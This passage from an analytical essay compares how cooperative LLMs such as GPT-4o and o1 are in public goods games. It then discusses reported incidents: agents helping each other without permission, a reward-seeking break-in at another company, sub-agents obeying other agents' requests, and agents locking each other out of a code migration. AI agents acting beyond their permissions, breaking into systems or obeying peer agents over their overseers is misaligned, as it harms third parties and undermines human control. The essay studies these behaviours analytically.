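| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

The differences also added up to large losses for whole groups. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less in later rounds.

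Reinforcement learning is only one possible cause. Another is longer reasoning, whatever training produced it. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o divide its decision into steps, without changing its weights, and its cooperation fell from 96 per cent with one step to 33 per cent with fifteen. That 63-point fall is most of the 76-point difference between GPT-4o and o1. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first decision also reduced cooperation, by 57.7 per cent. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That instruction could lower cooperation however long the plan is.

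When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, its cooperation fell by only 6 points in the public goods game and 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without reasoning. Reasoning therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation, and how each company trained its models must matter a great deal.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested more models in a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The total grew by 60 per cent before the group shared it. Each agent could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members couldn't. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer.

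| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 |

The models above o1-mini in the table are all ordinary models, and each contributed more on average than any reasoning model. The prompt set no goal, so an instruction to maximise their own payoff can't explain why the reasoning models contributed less. Some of them introduced that goal themselves. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

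But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, whereas GPT-4o contributed less when Li and Shirado lengthened its reasoning. Only o3-mini's increase from low to medium reasoning is reasonably secure, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting just once. In that run, agents contributed at least 15 tokens about two thirds of the time and at most five about 30 per cent of the time, so the average combines two opposite kinds of behaviour.

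How much a model cooperates also depends on the details of the game, which a single cooperation score would hide. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens in this longer game and never free-rode, although it cooperated in only 23 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials. In the longer game it could contribute part of its tokens, see what others had done and be rewarded for generosity.

Neither study can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Every reasoning model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from the effect of that company's training. Li and Shirado included four companies but compared finished models, and when they held the weights fixed, they tested the effect of reasoning length rather than training. Liu and colleagues did compare training stages, and found that most of the fall in cooperation occurred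 before the final stage. All the models in the two public goods studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may behave differently.

Even if reinforcement learning caused the free-riding, that wouldn't show that it causes obstruction. In Li and Shirado's games, a player could also pay to punish someone who had treated a third player unfairly. GPT-4o did so 98 per cent of the time and o1 only 59 per cent. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 was withdrawing its help rather than attacking others. When they reasoned, Claude and DeepSeek punished more in some games and less in others. In the longer game, a player could pay one token to take three from another, but every model rewarded others more often than it punished them.

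An agent that refuses to contribute in Li and Shirado's game places a weight of at most one third on others. This is below 0.375, the weight at which blocking a colleague on the build server stops being worthwhile. But a model may treat destroying a colleague's work as worse than declining to help, and a single weight cannot express that difference. Refusals in a public goods game therefore poorly predict what the same model would do if it were allowed to stop other agents' jobs.

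### Agents that gave up their own scores

One clear case suggests that outcome-based training does not teach agents to obstruct their co-workers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test helped each other without permission, and some did so even though it lowered their own scores. OpenAI attributes the start of such cooperation to multi-agent training.

Meinke offers the wider incident as an example of reward-seeking. Training surely never rewarded a break-in at another company, so the agents must have arrived at the idea by pursuing a high score. Reward-seeking may well explain the break-in, but it doesn't explain why an agent would lower its own score to benefit others. A pure reward-seeker would do that only if it believed it shared in their success.

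The agents may have learned this belief, or a habit that works like it, from a shared reward. Suppose five agents train together and each receives the sum of all five results. One of them can give up its own 0.4 chance of success to gather information that raises each of the others' chances by 0.15. The expected sum rises by 4 × 0.15 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training reinforces the sacrifice. Under individual reward, the agent would lose 0.4 and training would discourage the sacrifice. An agent that learned to make such sacrifices might go on making them in a test that scores every agent separately. It would then have carried over a habit of helping, rather than obstructing, to a setting where the habit no longer raised its reward, as the fourth premise requires.

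An agent could make the same sacrifices by following instructions, without any regard for the group. Some developers reward sub-agents for the whole team's final answer. A sub-agent may then do best by carrying out whatever the lead agent asks, whether or not it understands how its work contributes to that answer. If it learned to treat messages it encounters as assignments, it might obey another agent's request even when doing so lowered its own score.

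Shared reward and instruction-following predict different behaviour. If shared reward is the cause, agents should sacrifice more when the group stands to gain more, even if nobody asks them to. If instruction-following is the cause, they should respond to requests even when the group gains little. METR's account of the incident seems to include both kinds of behaviour. Some agents acted on assignments from others, while some weighed the group's benefit against their own risk without being asked. Obedience alone doesn't easily explain the agents who acted on their own initiative, and shared reward alone doesn't explain why recruitment by other agents mattered so much.

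OpenAI's statement fits either account, because multi-agent training can involve a shared reward, obedience to a lead agent, or both. Comparing these agents with the Claude agents that locked each other out during a code migration doesn't help much either, since those had incompatible orders and could not all succeed. A better test would compare agents before and after multi-agent training, separately varying how much the group gains from a sacrifice and whether another agent asks for it.

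The two habits would lead to obstruction in different situations. An agent that learned to raise its group's total might protect every member but still obstruct an outsider who competed with the group, whereas one that learned to follow requests might leave the outsider alone until another agent asked it to stop the outsider's job.
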